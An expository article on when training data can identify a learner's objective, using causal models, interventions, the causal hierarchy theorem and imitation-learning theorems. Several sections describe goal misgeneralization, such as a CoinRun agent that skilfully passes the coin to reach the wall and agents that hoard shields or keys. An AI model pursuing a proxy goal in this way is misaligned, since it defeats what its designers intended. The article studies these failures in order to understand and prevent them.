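# Causal structure and interventional data as conditions for identifying a learner's objective

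## Causal models, interventions and what it means to identify an objective

Machine-learning systems learn from examples, which usually contain more regularities than the designer had in mind. Photographs of birds tend to include branches, and film of a careful driver shows a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. If two features appear together throughout the training data, a learner can do equally well by acting on either, and the difference shows only later, when one appears without the other. The *intended feature* is the one the designer wants the learner to act on, and a *proxy feature* is one that accompanies it in training but may not afterwards. Statisticians call the question of whether data can determine which of the two matters a problem of identification. Much of the research on this problem, both for learned objectives and in the health and social sciences,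 uses the theory of causal models that the computer scientist Judea Pearl surveyed in *Causal inference in statistics* (2009).

### Causal models

A *structural causal model* is a set of variables, each computed from its direct causes and an independent noise term. Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, write each variable's equation as $x_i := f_i(pa_i, \epsilon_i)$, where $pa_i$ holds the values of the direct causes, or parents, and $\epsilon_i$ covers everything the model leaves out. If $x$ is the severity of a disease and $y$ the severity of a symptom, the equation might be $y := \beta x + \epsilon$. The sign $:=$ marks an assignment, so the equation cannot be rearranged to make the disease depend on the symptom. Worsening the disease worsens the symptom, but suppressing the symptom does not change the disease. Drawing an arrow from each cause to its effect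 turns the equations into a causal graph, which must not contain loops.

An *intervention*, $do(x)$, sets a variable to a value from outside and so cuts it off from its usual causes. In the model, this means replacing the variable's equation with a constant and leaving all the other equations unchanged. Kaddour and colleagues use an espresso machine as an example. The barometer's reading $x$ is a good guide to the boiler pressure $y$, so $P(y \mid x)$ peaks near the reading. But breaking the barometer and forcing it to read zero doesn't affect the boiler, so $P(y \mid do(x))$ is $P(y)$. Data are *observational* if nobody intervened on the variables in question while recording them, and *interventional* if somebody intervened on at least one.

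Assuming that the other equations stay the same is a substantive assumption about the world, and it also lets us describe a change of setting. An *environment* is one setting in which someone collects data, and environments differ in some mechanisms and share the rest. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) treat any shift away from the training data as a softer kind of intervention that gives a variable a new distribution instead of a fixed value. For example, weather reports might start to arrive from a hotter country.

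A *counterfactual* is what would have happened in the same case had one variable been different. A farmer whose colleague slipped on a wet path may ask whether the path would have been safe that day with the sprinkler off. To compute the answer, one infers the noise terms from what actually happened, replaces the sprinkler's equation with "off", and then recalculates the slipperiness with that day's rain unchanged. Calculating the effect of switching sprinklers off as a general policy instead requires averaging over all the weather the farm might have.

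Confounding and selection can both produce misleading correlations. A *confounder* is a common cause of two variables that makes them correlate though neither causes the other. If a doctor gives expensive treatments to very ill patients and cheap ones to patients who are nearly well, expensive treatments will correlate with worse outcomes even if both work equally well. *Selection* produces a correlation through the way cases enter the data. If a college admits anyone strong in either mathematics or sport, the two abilities will be negatively correlated among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants.

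Researchers can't determine causal effects from correlations alone, however large the sample. Pearl calls a concept associational if it can be defined from the joint distribution of the observed variables, and causal if it can't, and he classes confounding as causal. If confounding had a purely statistical definition, researchers could find the confounders in observational data, adjust for them and estimate causal effects without making any causal assumptions. More data gradually reduces the influence of a prior guess about a statistical parameter, but the influence of a causal assumption stays substantial at any sample size.

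### When a quantity is identifiable

A quantity is *identifiable* if all models that fit the data and the stated assumptions give it the same value. For the effect of an intervention, *On the Definition of Identifiability* requires that $P(y \mid do(x))$ be the same in any two models that have the same causal graph and observational distribution and give positive probability to every combination of values.

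The doctor shows both outcomes. Suppose the records include each patient's condition $x$ before treatment, and that nothing else influences both treatment $t$ and outcome $y$. Then every model that fits must give

$$P(y \mid do(t)) = \sum_x P(y \mid t, x)\,P(x),$$

which amounts to comparing patients who started out equally ill and then averaging over the whole population. If nobody wrote the initial condition down, a model in which the expensive treatment does nothing and another in which it does harm can both reproduce the records exactly. Kaddour and colleagues stress that no quantity of further data of the same kind will choose between them.

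The formula depends on the clause about positive probability. If a doctor never gives the cheap treatment to very ill patients, the records contain no such cases to compare, so they lack a number the formula needs. The same problem arises whenever two variables never vary separately, even if the records are complete.

Identifiability also always depends on the assumptions. Methods that try to recover the causal graph itself from observational data typically assume *faithfulness*, meaning that every independence in the data reflects a missing link in the graph. Pearl counts faithfulness as a causal assumption, so these methods also follow his rule that causal conclusions require causal assumptions.

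Objectives need a slightly looser notion of agreement. An agent that earns 20 points for a success has the same reasons to act as one that earns 10, so it shouldn't matter if data fail to separate the two. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, a survey for mathematicians, recalls the classical theorem behind this, von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that consistent preferences over gambles determine a utility function only up to its scale and zero point. It is therefore sensible to compare objectives by behaviour, as Friedl and colleagues do. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two objectives if both have the same set of optimal policies (rules for choosing actions) under every training distribution. On this reading, an objective is identifiable when every objective that fits the training data and the assumptions makes the same behaviour optimal in the new situations that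 matter.

### The coin at the wall

The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022). Reinforcement learning trains an agent by giving it a numerical reward for what it does. Here the agent plays CoinRun, a video game with levels generated by a program. The agent starts at the left and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns a reward of 10 and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. In every training level the coin is at the right-hand end, next to a wall, but in the test levels it can be anywhere the agent can reach.

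Four variables describe the set-up: the level design $L$, the coin position $C$, the wall position $W$ and the reward $R$. The level design determines where the coin and the wall go, so the graph has arrows from $L$ to $C$ and $W$. The coin's position affects the reward, so there is also an arrow from $C$ to $R$. (The agent's path has an arrow into $R$ too, since the agent must get to the coin.) There is no arrow from $W$ to $R$, but the wall and the reward are still correlated in training because the level design is a common cause. It determines the wall's position directly and influences the reward through the coin's position.

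Now consider two candidate rules for the reward:

$$R_{\text{coin}} = 10 \text{ if the path reaches } C, \qquad R_{\text{wall}} = 10 \text{ if the path reaches } W,$$

and zero otherwise. With the coin against the wall, reaching the one amounts to reaching the other, and every training episode fits both rules. A million more levels from the same generator would fit both too. Under the intervention $do(C = \text{middle})$, an agent that jumps over the coin and runs on to the wall earns nothing by the coin rule and 10 by the wall rule, so a single such episode, with its reward on record, rules one of them out.

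*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) names the two sorts of level. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *distinguishing* if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a stated margin. The definition deliberately considers only whether pursuing the proxy goal can lose true reward, not the reverse, because training has nothing to correct without such a loss.

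Unlike the case of the doctor with incomplete records, the coin example hides nothing from the agent, which sees the coin and the wall on the screen in every level. The problem is that the positive-probability condition fails, because no training level has a coin away from the wall. Selection could have produced the same training set if a generator had placed coins at random and an engineer had discarded every level where the coin was not at the wall. The remaining levels would look the same to the learner, although the causal process behind them would be different.

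The proxy "move right" fits the training levels as well as "move to the wall" does, and Langosco and colleagues' follow-up tests supported it as the better description of what their agent did. The choice between the two proxies makes little difference to the argument.

### Two different questions

People often run two identification questions together, and the coin is a good place to pull them apart.

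One question about the environment is whether the training data determine which feature produces the reward, the label or the expert's action. In the coin example they do not, because the coin rule and the wall rule both fit the training levels. The designer knows the answer, having written the coin rule, but the training levels do not contain it. The same question arises for labels, since a bird classifier may be responding to boughs. It also arises for experts, since a recording shows what a driver did but not what the driver was reacting to.

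The other question is whether an observer can determine which objective a trained agent acts on. Knowing the reward rule is not enough. Levine notes that agents trained on a reward often do not adopt it as their goal, and that the same behaviour is consistent with many pairings of a goal with a model of the world. Suppose an agent runs straight past a coin in the middle of a level and stops at the wall. Its goal may be the wall. Its goal may also be the coin, if in its model of the world coins are always at walls, so that it does not recognise the yellow disc it just passed as a coin. Even an observer who knows the goal may be unable to predict what the agent will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical system with a known target and two possible internal models. Both models fit everything seen so far,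 but they imply different treatments once a second drug holds the patient's blood pressure fixed.

Whether the training data can distinguish two objectives does not settle which one the agent learns. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect apples in a small grid world where monsters chased it and shields protected it. The agent received reward for apples and never for shields, so its training data was enough to tell the two apart. But training episodes were short and monsters were nearly always present. In longer episodes, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples even when no monsters were left. Shah and colleagues also observe that when two functions fit the training data equally well, the model's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) and accidents such as the random starting point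 decide which one training produces. An agent trained only on coins at walls could therefore end up pursuing coins, even though nothing in its data required it to.

The two questions also call for different experiments, even when the manipulation looks the same. Moving the coin during training, with the reward switched on, gives the learner evidence about the reward. An observer who wants evidence about the agent can move the coin after training and watch where the agent goes, with no need for a reward.

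### Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization

*Causal confusion* occurs when a learner relies on a correlate of the expert's action, label or reward instead of its cause. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) introduced the term in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They also call it causal misidentification, and they define it for *cloned* policies, which a system learns by copying an expert's recorded actions. In their example, a dashboard light comes on because the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can score well on the recordings by braking whenever the light is on, but it drives badly on the road. An identical network with the dashboard masked out drives better.

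Accounts differ on what the confounder is in this example. De Haan and colleagues identify it as the previous state and action, which influence everything in the network's current input. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) instead treats the road hazard as the confounder, a hidden common cause of the braking and the light. The use of the term "causal confusion" has also widened since 2019. *GABRIL* (2025), which uses records of where humans look to train imitators, applies it to any agent that attends to non-causal factors, in reinforcement learning as well as imitation. In that wider sense, a CoinRun agent is causally confused if its decisions depend on the wall instead of the coin.

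*Goal misgeneralization* is a trained agent's competent pursuit, in new situations, of a goal other than the one it was trained for. The textbook case is the CoinRun agent that skilfully dodges every enemy, passes the coin and arrives at the wall. Formal definitions differ slightly. Langosco and colleagues require low reward in the new environment, together with behaviour that a model of a goal-directed agent explains better than a model of an aimless device. Shah and colleagues add that the agent must still be capable of the intended goal, meaning that a little further tuning would get it to take the coin; otherwise they call it a capability failure. They explicitly do not require the agent to represent a goal internally. Friedl and colleagues require more competence. The agent must be optimal for the intended objective throughout training, and in the new situations it must be optimal for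 some other objective while doing very badly on the intended one.

Causal confusion thus concerns what the agent's decisions depend on, and it can already be present during training, even when the agent's score is perfect. Goal misgeneralization is defined by how the agent behaves after something has changed, and it requires that the behaviour still be skilful.

Causal confusion and goal misgeneralization can each occur without the other. An agent that steers by the wall and falls into the first pit in unfamiliar levels is causally confused, but it is not competently pursuing any goal. The opposite happened in a maze that Langosco and colleagues built, where the agent was rewarded only for opening chests and each chest used up a key. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining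 chests, although the surplus keys were worthless. This is goal misgeneralization without causal confusion. Keys do cause reward, since no chest opens without one, but the agent kept collecting them when it already had more than it could use. A method that removes only non-causal features would therefore not remove the keys.

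## Proofs that observational data leave the cause undetermined

Two coins are enough to show that a complete record of correlations can leave the effect of an intervention open. Let $X$ be a fair coin, and let $Y$ copy $X$ with an error in 10% of cases. The joint distribution is then

$$P(0,0) = P(1,1) = 0.45, \qquad P(0,1) = P(1,0) = 0.05.$$

Reversing the arrow, so that $Y$ is the fair coin and $X$ copies it with 10% error, gives the same four probabilities. So does a hidden common cause $H$, where $H$ is a fair coin that nobody records, $X$ equals $H$, and $Y$ copies $H$ with 10% error. The models differ only in the probabilities they give under intervention.

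| Model | Equations | $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1))$ | $P(X{=}1 \mid do(Y{=}1))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | $X$ fair, $Y$ copies $X$ | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | $Y$ fair, $X$ copies $Y$ | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Common cause | $H$ fair, $X$ and $Y$ copy $H$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Which model is true matters to someone who plans to set $X$, but not to someone who only wants to guess $Y$ from $X$, because guessing that they match is right 90% of the time in every model. Timestamps showing that $X$ always comes before $Y$ would rule out the reversed model, but not the common-cause model.

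Models that combine a direct influence with a hidden cause widen the range further. In half of all cases $X$ is 1 without intervention, and $Y$ is 1 in nine-tenths of those, which contributes 0.45 to $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1))$. In the other half $X$ is 0, and the data don't show how often $Y$ would have been 1 if $X$ had been forced to 1. It could have been never or always, so $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1))$ can lie anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95.

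### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) proves that something similar to the coin example holds for every structural causal model. It sorts questions into three layers. Layer 1 contains ordinary probabilities such as $P(y \mid x)$. Layer 2 contains the results of interventions, $P(y \mid do(x))$, including plain observation as the intervention that changes nothing. Layer 3 contains joint probabilities across interventions that nobody could carry out together, such as the chance that the same patient would live if treated and die if not.

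In their example, a drug helps patients with a natural resistance to a disease and harms everyone else. Physicians mostly prescribe it for high blood pressure, which in this model only resistant patients develop. At layer 1 the drug looks effective, because 74% of treated patients survive against 32% of untreated ones. At layer 2 it looks harmful, because 25% of patients would survive if everyone had to take it and 40% if nobody did. At layer 3, the model's equations imply that about 2% of the untreated patients who died would have lived with the drug. No trial could measure this figure, because the same patient can't be both treated and untreated.

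A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one in a given model if every model that agrees with the given model on the lower layer also agrees with it on the higher one. If layer 2 collapsed to layer 1, correlations would determine every causal effect. The causal hierarchy theorem is that collapse almost never happens. More precisely, Bareinboim and colleagues represent each model by its layer 3 probabilities, as a point in a many-dimensional cube, and show that the points where any collapse occurs have zero volume. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution therefore has zero probability of being one where a layer collapses.

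The qualification "almost" is needed only for the step from layer 2 to layer 3. For example, if $Y$ copies a coin $X$ without error, experiments on the two determine every counterfactual. Layer 2 never collapses to layer 1, and *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) extends that result to models with infinitely many variables.

Suppose some variable in the true model depends on another. The proof uses a second model in which a single hidden variable sets all the observed ones, with its distribution chosen to reproduce the observed probabilities. In this second model, intervening on one observed variable changes none of the others, just as in the common-cause model of the coins.

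If no variable in the true model depends on another, the rival needs a dependence that leaves no trace in the data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery look like two independent fair coins. In the true model the treatment does nothing, so half of all patients would recover if everyone took it. In the rival, the treatment cures a particular quarter of the patients, none of whom ever takes it of their own accord, and forcing it on everyone raises recovery to three-quarters. A missing correlation is therefore no proof of a missing effect. (Faithfulness would exclude this rival.)

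The step from layer 2 to layer 3 takes more care because the rival model must preserve every experimental result. Ibeling and Icard start from a population in which half the patients recover whether or not they are treated, and half never recover. They then move a small share $\varepsilon$ of the patients into a group that recovers only if treated, and an equal share into a group that recovers only if untreated. Recovery is still 50% in both arms of any trial, but the treatment now determines the outcome for some patients, which it did not do in the original population.

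The theorem rules out deriving the whole of layer 2 from layer 1 with no assumptions. It guarantees that some question at the higher layer stays open, but a particular effect may still be identifiable once one adds a causal assumption. This result is narrower than its slogan, "no causes in, no causes out", may suggest, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result.

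### Why more data and larger networks do not help

Any sequence of recorded tosses has the same probability under all three coin models, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them stays at 1 however many tosses are recorded. *The Causal Description Gap* (2026) measures the missing information in bits. In the family of models it studies, with $n$ variables, a fixed number of bits can be enough to answer every observational question, while answering the interventional questions takes a number of bits that grows as $n^2$. Even infinite observational data do not close this gap. The result is for a worst case, so other families may have smaller gaps. Records from a changed setting provide a different kind of evidence, but a learner generally also needs labels showing which setting each record came from.

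A larger network does not solve this problem, even though a neural network with enough units can approximate any function. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) defines a *neural causal model*, in which a network computes each variable from its parents and random noise, and variables can share noise to represent a hidden common cause. The paper proves that for every structural causal model, some neural causal model matches it at all three layers. But it also proves a neural version of the hierarchy theorem, which states that for almost every true model, some network matches it perfectly on the lower layer and is wrong on a higher one.

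The two results are compatible because a class of networks rich enough to contain the true model also contains the competing causal models, and a training loss computed from observations is the same for all of them. In the coin example, training could produce the forward, the reversed or the common-cause model with the same loss.

Xia and colleagues restore identification by building a known causal graph into the network. Their method in effect trains two networks that fit the data and are consistent with the graph, where one maximizes the effect of interest and the other minimizes it. If both give the same value, so does every other network that meets these conditions, and the effect is identifiable. Given a graph in which $X$ affects $Y$ and a hidden cause may affect both, the coin networks would give 0.95 and 0.45, and the method would report failure. Without the hidden cause in the graph,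 both would have to give 0.9.

A reinforcement learning agent acts and observes the results, but its data are interventional only for the variables it sets. The CoinRun agent chooses its movements but not the coin's position, so its training data about the coin are purely observational. For an agent that learns from someone else's log, *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) constructs pairs of decision problems that produce the same log even though the same actions have different effects in each.

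### Partial and perfect correlation

It is easy to blame "spurious correlation" for two failures that need different remedies.

Suppose an intended feature $C$ and a proxy $W$ agree in 95% of cases, and let $R$ be the reward or label. Because the correlation is partial, all combinations of $C$ and $W$ eventually occur, and a long enough record gives $P(R \mid C, W)$ for each. If $R$ follows $C$, the record will show that $W$ adds nothing once $C$ is known, but not why $R$ follows $C$. $C$ might cause $R$, $R$ might cause $C$, or a hidden variable might cause both. As with the coins, knowing the full conditional distribution doesn't determine the cause.

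With perfect correlation, as between the coin and the wall, even the conditional distribution is incomplete, and $P(R \mid C{=}1, W{=}0)$ could be anything. Assuming a simple formula doesn't help. Let

$$R = aC + bW.$$

When $C = W$ throughout, the data determine only the sum $a + b$. If that sum is 10, then $(a, b) = (10, 0)$, which rewards the coin, fits exactly as well as $(0, 10)$, which rewards the wall, or $(20, -10)$, which rewards the coin and punishes the wall. Knowing that there is no hidden cause does not help. Knowing that there is no arrow from $W$ to $R$ would help, but the data were supposed to establish whether that arrow exists. The problem can arise even without randomness. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies deterministic models that share one recorded history but differ under intervention.

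Fixing the failure under partial correlation requires an intervention or a causal assumption; more naturally occurring mismatches between $C$ and $W$ are not enough. Under perfect correlation, a few mismatches may be enough, even accidental ones. In CoinRun, for example, a level generator that misplaced one coin in twenty would have provided the missing evidence.

A result by Bellot and colleagues shows how the difficulty grows as the telling cases become rarer. In their medical example, suppose the second drug fixes the patient's blood pressure at $z$. Write $P_d(z, Y{=}1)$ for the probability, under treatment $d$, of seeing blood pressure $z$ together with a good outcome. The smallest advantage that treatment 1 could have over treatment 0 in the system's internal model is

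$$P_1(z, Y{=}1) + P_0(z, Y{=}0) - 1.$$

In the example, $z$ occurs in 40% of the recorded cases and the advantage could be anything from $-0.4$ to $0.8$, so an observer can't rule out either treatment. As $z$ becomes rarer, both probabilities shrink towards zero and the lower bound falls towards $-1$, the lowest possible value. If $z$ always occurs, the lower and upper bounds are equal. A value that never appears in training, such as a coin away from the wall, is the extreme case in which the observer learns nothing from past behaviour.

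### When the form of the equations reveals the direction

Some assumptions about the equations make it possible to infer the direction of an arrow from observational data alone. In the best-known case, which Ibeling and Icard cite, observational data determine the whole model if all equations are linear, the noise is not Gaussian (bell-shaped) and there are no hidden common causes.

Suppose $X$ is the roll of a fair die and $Y$ is $X$ plus 0 or 1, depending on the toss of a fair coin. The noise $Y - X$ is 0 or 1 with equal probability whatever the roll. But $X$ cannot be written as a function of $Y$ plus noise that is independent of $Y$. If $Y$ is 4, $X$ is equally likely to be 3 or 4. If $Y$ is 1, $X$ must be 1, and if $Y$ is 7, $X$ must be 6. The noise would therefore have to depend on $Y$. If $X$ and the noise were both Gaussian, a linear equation with independent noise would fit equally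 well in both directions.

*Additive-noise models* extend this to curves by assuming $Y := f(X) + N$, with the noise $N$ independent of $X$. For most curved functions $f$, $X$ cannot also be written as a function of $Y$ plus independent noise, so if the assumption holds, the direction that fits is the causal one.

None of this contradicts the hierarchy theorem. A process could generate $Y$ first, then pick $X$ from a table of probabilities with one row for each value of $Y$, and produce exactly the same data as the die. Only the assumption rules out such a process. If neither direction leaves independent noise, some part of the assumption must be false. But when one direction fits, the data can't rule out a process of some other form running the opposite way. The approach fails altogether when $X$ and $Y$ are perfectly correlated, because an exact copy leaves no noise to examine. Passive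 causal discovery can also fail on recordings of an expert, for reasons specific to imitation.

### Whether a preference for simple models fills the gap

One objection is that a learner that prefers simple explanations might discard the rival models and arrive at the right cause. The common-cause model needs an extra variable, and the model in which the treatment cures only people who never take it needs a remarkable coincidence.

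A preference for the model with fewer parameters would sometimes pick the forward model. Suppose $X$ is a biased coin that lands on 1 in 80% of tosses, and $Y$ copies it with 10% error as before. The forward model needs two parameters, the bias and the error rate. The reversed model needs three: the probability that $Y$ is 1 (74%), the probability that $X$ differs from $Y$ when $Y$ is 1 (about 3%), and the same probability when $Y$ is 0 (about 31%).

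With the fair coin there is a tie, because both directions need the same two numbers. If $X$ instead equals a biased hidden coin and $Y$ copies that coin with error, the data are the same as for the biased forward model. The preference then selects the forward model, which gives $P(Y{=}1 \mid do(X{=}1)) = 0.9$, but the true value is 0.74. So the preference succeeds when the true causal structure is simple in the way the preference assumes. That is a causal assumption, and observational data can't test it against rivals that generate the same data. Ibeling and Icard prove a related result for counterfactuals, that no assumption strong enough to license arbitrary counterfactual conclusions is statistically verifiable, even with unlimited experiments.

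Faithfulness is probably the most defensible assumption of this kind. Ibeling and Icard recall that, for any fixed graph, the parameter settings that violate it have measure zero, so a violation requires an exact cancellation. But assuming faithfulness doesn't distinguish the forward coins from the reversed coins, because they have the same link and differ only in the arrow's direction.

What the learner finds simple also matters for learned objectives. "Move right" is a shorter rule than "find the coin", and the follow-up tests by Langosco and colleagues supported the shorter rule. If the agent learned that rule because it was simpler, then simplicity favored the proxy. A designer could rely on simplicity only by knowing beforehand that the learner finds the intended feature simpler.

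## Theorems on imitation: what an expert's recorded actions reveal

If the intended feature may not be the simplest one for the learner, a designer might instead record an expert who already acts on that feature. Several theorems establish when an imitator does not need to know what the expert was reacting to.

### Matching the expert under every intervention

De Haan and colleagues describe each moment $t$ by $n$ state variables $X_1^t, \dots, X_n^t$ and the expert's action $A^t$. The previous state and action, $Z^t = [X^{t-1}, A^{t-1}]$, influence all the present state variables. An unknown subset of these variables causes the expert's action, and the rest are *nuisance variables*. In the driving example, the pedestrian is a cause and the dashboard light is a nuisance variable. The light is correlated with the action because drivers who were braking a moment ago are usually still braking.

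Each state variable either has an arrow to the action or lacks one, which makes $2^n$ possible graphs. Let $G^*$ be the expert's graph and $\hat G$ the learner's. Proposition 1 of de Haan and colleagues assumes that the learner's model is faithful and that it predicts the expert's response correctly however someone sets the state variables:

$$p_{G^*}(A \mid do(X)) = p_{\hat G}(A \mid do(X)) \quad \text{for all } X \text{ and } A.$$

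The conclusion is that $\hat G = G^*$. The proof has four steps.

1. Setting the state variables from outside deletes every arrow from $Z$ into them. The dashboard light, for example, no longer depends on earlier braking.
2. In the graph that remains, a state variable can be connected to the action only by its own direct arrow. The variables separated from $A$ are therefore exactly those with no arrow to $A$.
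3. By faithfulness, these are also exactly the variables that are statistically independent of $A$ under the intervention.
4. The two models agree on $p(A \mid do(X))$, so they agree on which variables are independent of $A$, and therefore on which arrows are missing. Graphs in this family differ only in those arrows, so the two graphs are the same.

Without faithfulness, a learner could draw an arrow from the dashboard light, give it no weight, and match the expert everywhere with the wrong graph. Step 3 also needs the expert's model to be faithful, although this condition is stated only for the learner's model in the proposition. An expert who brakes exactly when two signals differ would violate it, because if an experimenter sets each signal by a fair coin, neither signal alone carries any information about the braking.

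The proposition requires agreement under every setting of the variables, including settings that will never occur on a road, so an imitator with the wrong graph may still drive well for a long time. Recordings of an undisturbed expert also don't generally supply the interventional probabilities. Even the right graph shows only which features the expert reacts to. It is the same whether a driver brakes for pedestrians to protect them or to avoid a fine.

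### Why deterministic transitions defeat passive discovery

In this model, if faithfulness holds, $X_i^t$ causes $A^t$ exactly when it carries information about $A^t$ beyond what $Z^t$ provides. Standard causal discovery algorithms run tests of this kind on recorded data, so it might be possible to find the graph without intervening.

De Haan and colleagues tried the test on MountainCar, a control task in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. They added the previous action to the state as a nuisance variable, then estimated the mutual information between each variable and the expert's action, which is the number of bits you learn about one by knowing the other.

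| State variable | Information about the action | The same, once the past is known |
|---|---|---|
| First cause | 0.377 bits | 0.013 bits |
| Second cause | 0.707 bits | 0.019 bits |
| Nuisance variable | 0.654 bits | 0.027 bits |

The nuisance variable is more informative about the action than one of the real causes is, so picking the strongest correlates would favor it over that cause. The conditional test also fails, because all three values in the last column are close to zero, and an algorithm that relied on them would infer that none of the variables affects the expert's action.

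The car's position and velocity follow exactly from its position, velocity and action one step earlier. The present state therefore adds no information to the past, which includes the previous action, so the true value in the last column should be zero in every row. The small differences from zero are presumably estimation error. The test would be more useful if random gusts pushed the car around, because its position would then contain information that the past did not determine.

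The same problem affects goals. De Haan and colleagues point out that in some tasks the state includes a goal, such as a target location, that stays constant throughout an episode. A constant goal can be predicted perfectly from its previous value, so the expert would appear to ignore it under the test.

The remaining option is to intervene, which De Haan and colleagues do by querying the expert or by running candidate policies and collecting the rewards. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, need only be able to choose each episode's starting state. They draw that state at random and let the expert act. Their algorithm keeps an observation if some starting variable is statistically dependent both on that observation and on an action within the expert's reaction time, and masks the rest.

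Under their assumptions, this procedure never masks a true cause, though it may keep some nuisance variables. One assumption is that the expert reacts only to observations that derive from the underlying state. Another is that the causal links are the same at every time step, so evidence from the start of an episode also applies to later steps. Choosing the starting state also removes a source of false positives. If the starting state were left to chance, the randomness that sets up an episode could affect both that state and the dashboard light, and the light would look like a possible cause.

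### An expert who sees more than the imitator

So far the imitator has had access to everything the expert reacts to and has only had to choose among its inputs. Imitation is harder if the recordings leave out something the expert reacts to.

Let $U$ be a fair coin that only the expert can see. The expert chooses $A = U$, and the reward is 1 if the action equals $U$ and 0 otherwise, so the expert always earns 1. The recordings contain equal numbers of zeros and ones. An imitator that chooses 1 with probability $q$ earns on average

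$$P(A = U) = \tfrac12 q + \tfrac12 (1 - q) = \tfrac12.$$

Copying the expert's action frequencies means setting $q = \tfrac12$, and no other value does better. A longer recording would only confirm that the expert chooses each action half the time.

*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses a version of this example and a more realistic one, in which drones film cars on a highway and record their positions and speeds. The drivers also react to the tail light of the car in front, which the drones cannot see. In a simple numerical version, an imitator that exactly reproduces the recorded probabilities earns a reward of 0.5, while the drivers earn 1.

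A missing input does no harm if the imitator can reconstruct it. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) describes a driver who reacts to car horns and an imitator that has cameras but no microphone. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds, so an imitator with all three views can work out what the driver heard and match the driver perfectly. Without the side camera, its reward falls to 0.5 whatever policy it follows.

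### The imitability criterion

Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance *imitable* if the recordings determine a policy that produces the expert's distribution of rewards in every model compatible with the causal graph. The imitator knows the graph but never sees the reward.

Their criterion requires a set $Z$ of variables that the imitator can observe before acting. (This $Z$ is a choice of inputs, unlike de Haan and colleagues' $Z^t$.) Deleting the arrows that leave the action $X$ removes its effects, so any remaining connection between $X$ and the reward $Y$ must come from the expert's reasons for acting. If $Z$ blocks every such connection, it satisfies the *$\pi$-backdoor criterion*. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert is imitable if and only if such a set exists, and that the imitator should then choose its action with the recorded probabilities $P(x \mid z)$.

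To see why such a set is enough, write out the imitator's reward distribution:

$$P(y \mid do(\pi)) = \sum_{z,x} P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid do(x), z) = \sum_{z,x} P(z)\,P(x \mid z)\,P(y \mid x, z) = P(y).$$

The middle step replaces $do(x)$ with observing $x$. This is valid because, among cases with the same $z$, the expert's action carries no further information about whatever else affects the reward. Conversely, if no set $Z$ blocks the connection, we can build a model like the hidden coin in which no imitator can match the expert.

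By this criterion, the tail light makes the highway drivers non-imitable because it affects both their actions and their reward. If it affected only their actions, the recorded positions and speeds would be enough to imitate them. Behavioural cloning, the ordinary method of copying an expert's actions, is valid if the imitator sees all of the expert's inputs and no hidden variable affects the action.

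Extra inputs can also make an imitator worse, even if they are perfectly accurate. In another version of the highway example, the recordings also show whether a car on the left brakes. Its driver responds to the tail light and the weather, and the weather also affects the reward. Among cases with the same braking, the tail light and the weather become correlated, much as mathematics and sport did among students admitted to the college. In a simulation, an imitator that ignored the left-hand car closely matched the expert's distribution of rewards, with a total difference in probabilities of 0.0018. The difference rose to 0.29 when the imitator used that car's braking as an input.

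Imitating the expert is a separate problem from identifying what the expert's reward depends on. Suppose the action affects some variable $W$, the reward depends only on $W$, and there are no hidden common causes. Copying the expert's action frequencies then reproduces the expert's distribution of rewards, whatever the reward function is. But the recordings are compatible with any dependence of the reward on $W$, so they leave the expert's objective completely unidentified. Conversely, in Zhang and colleagues' version of the hidden coin, the effect of every policy is identifiable if the rewards are recorded, but no policy matches the expert.

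Imitation is sometimes possible even when the criterion fails, because the criterion depends only on the graph and not on the recorded probabilities. In one of Zhang and colleagues' examples, the graph fails the criterion, but the recorded probabilities imply that always choosing action 0 gives an average reward of 0.82, the same as the expert's. Copying the expert's action frequencies would give only about 0.70. To find such a policy, the imitator needs a record of the reward or of other variables that carry all of the action's influence on the reward.

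### Several actions in a row

Most tasks involve more than one action, so a hidden variable can link an early action to a much later reward. In an example from Kumor and colleagues, two fair coins, $U_1$ and $U_2$, are hidden. The expert's first action equals $U_1$. A visible signal then equals 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match, and the expert's second action copies it. The reward is 1 if the actions differ when $U_2 = 1$ or match when $U_2 = 0$, so the expert always succeeds.

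The imitator has to guess the first action. It then sees the same signal as the expert, but without knowing $U_1$ it learns nothing about $U_2$, and it earns 0.5. An older backdoor criterion, designed for estimating the effects of sequences of actions, holds in this example even though imitation fails, so it cannot guarantee imitation.

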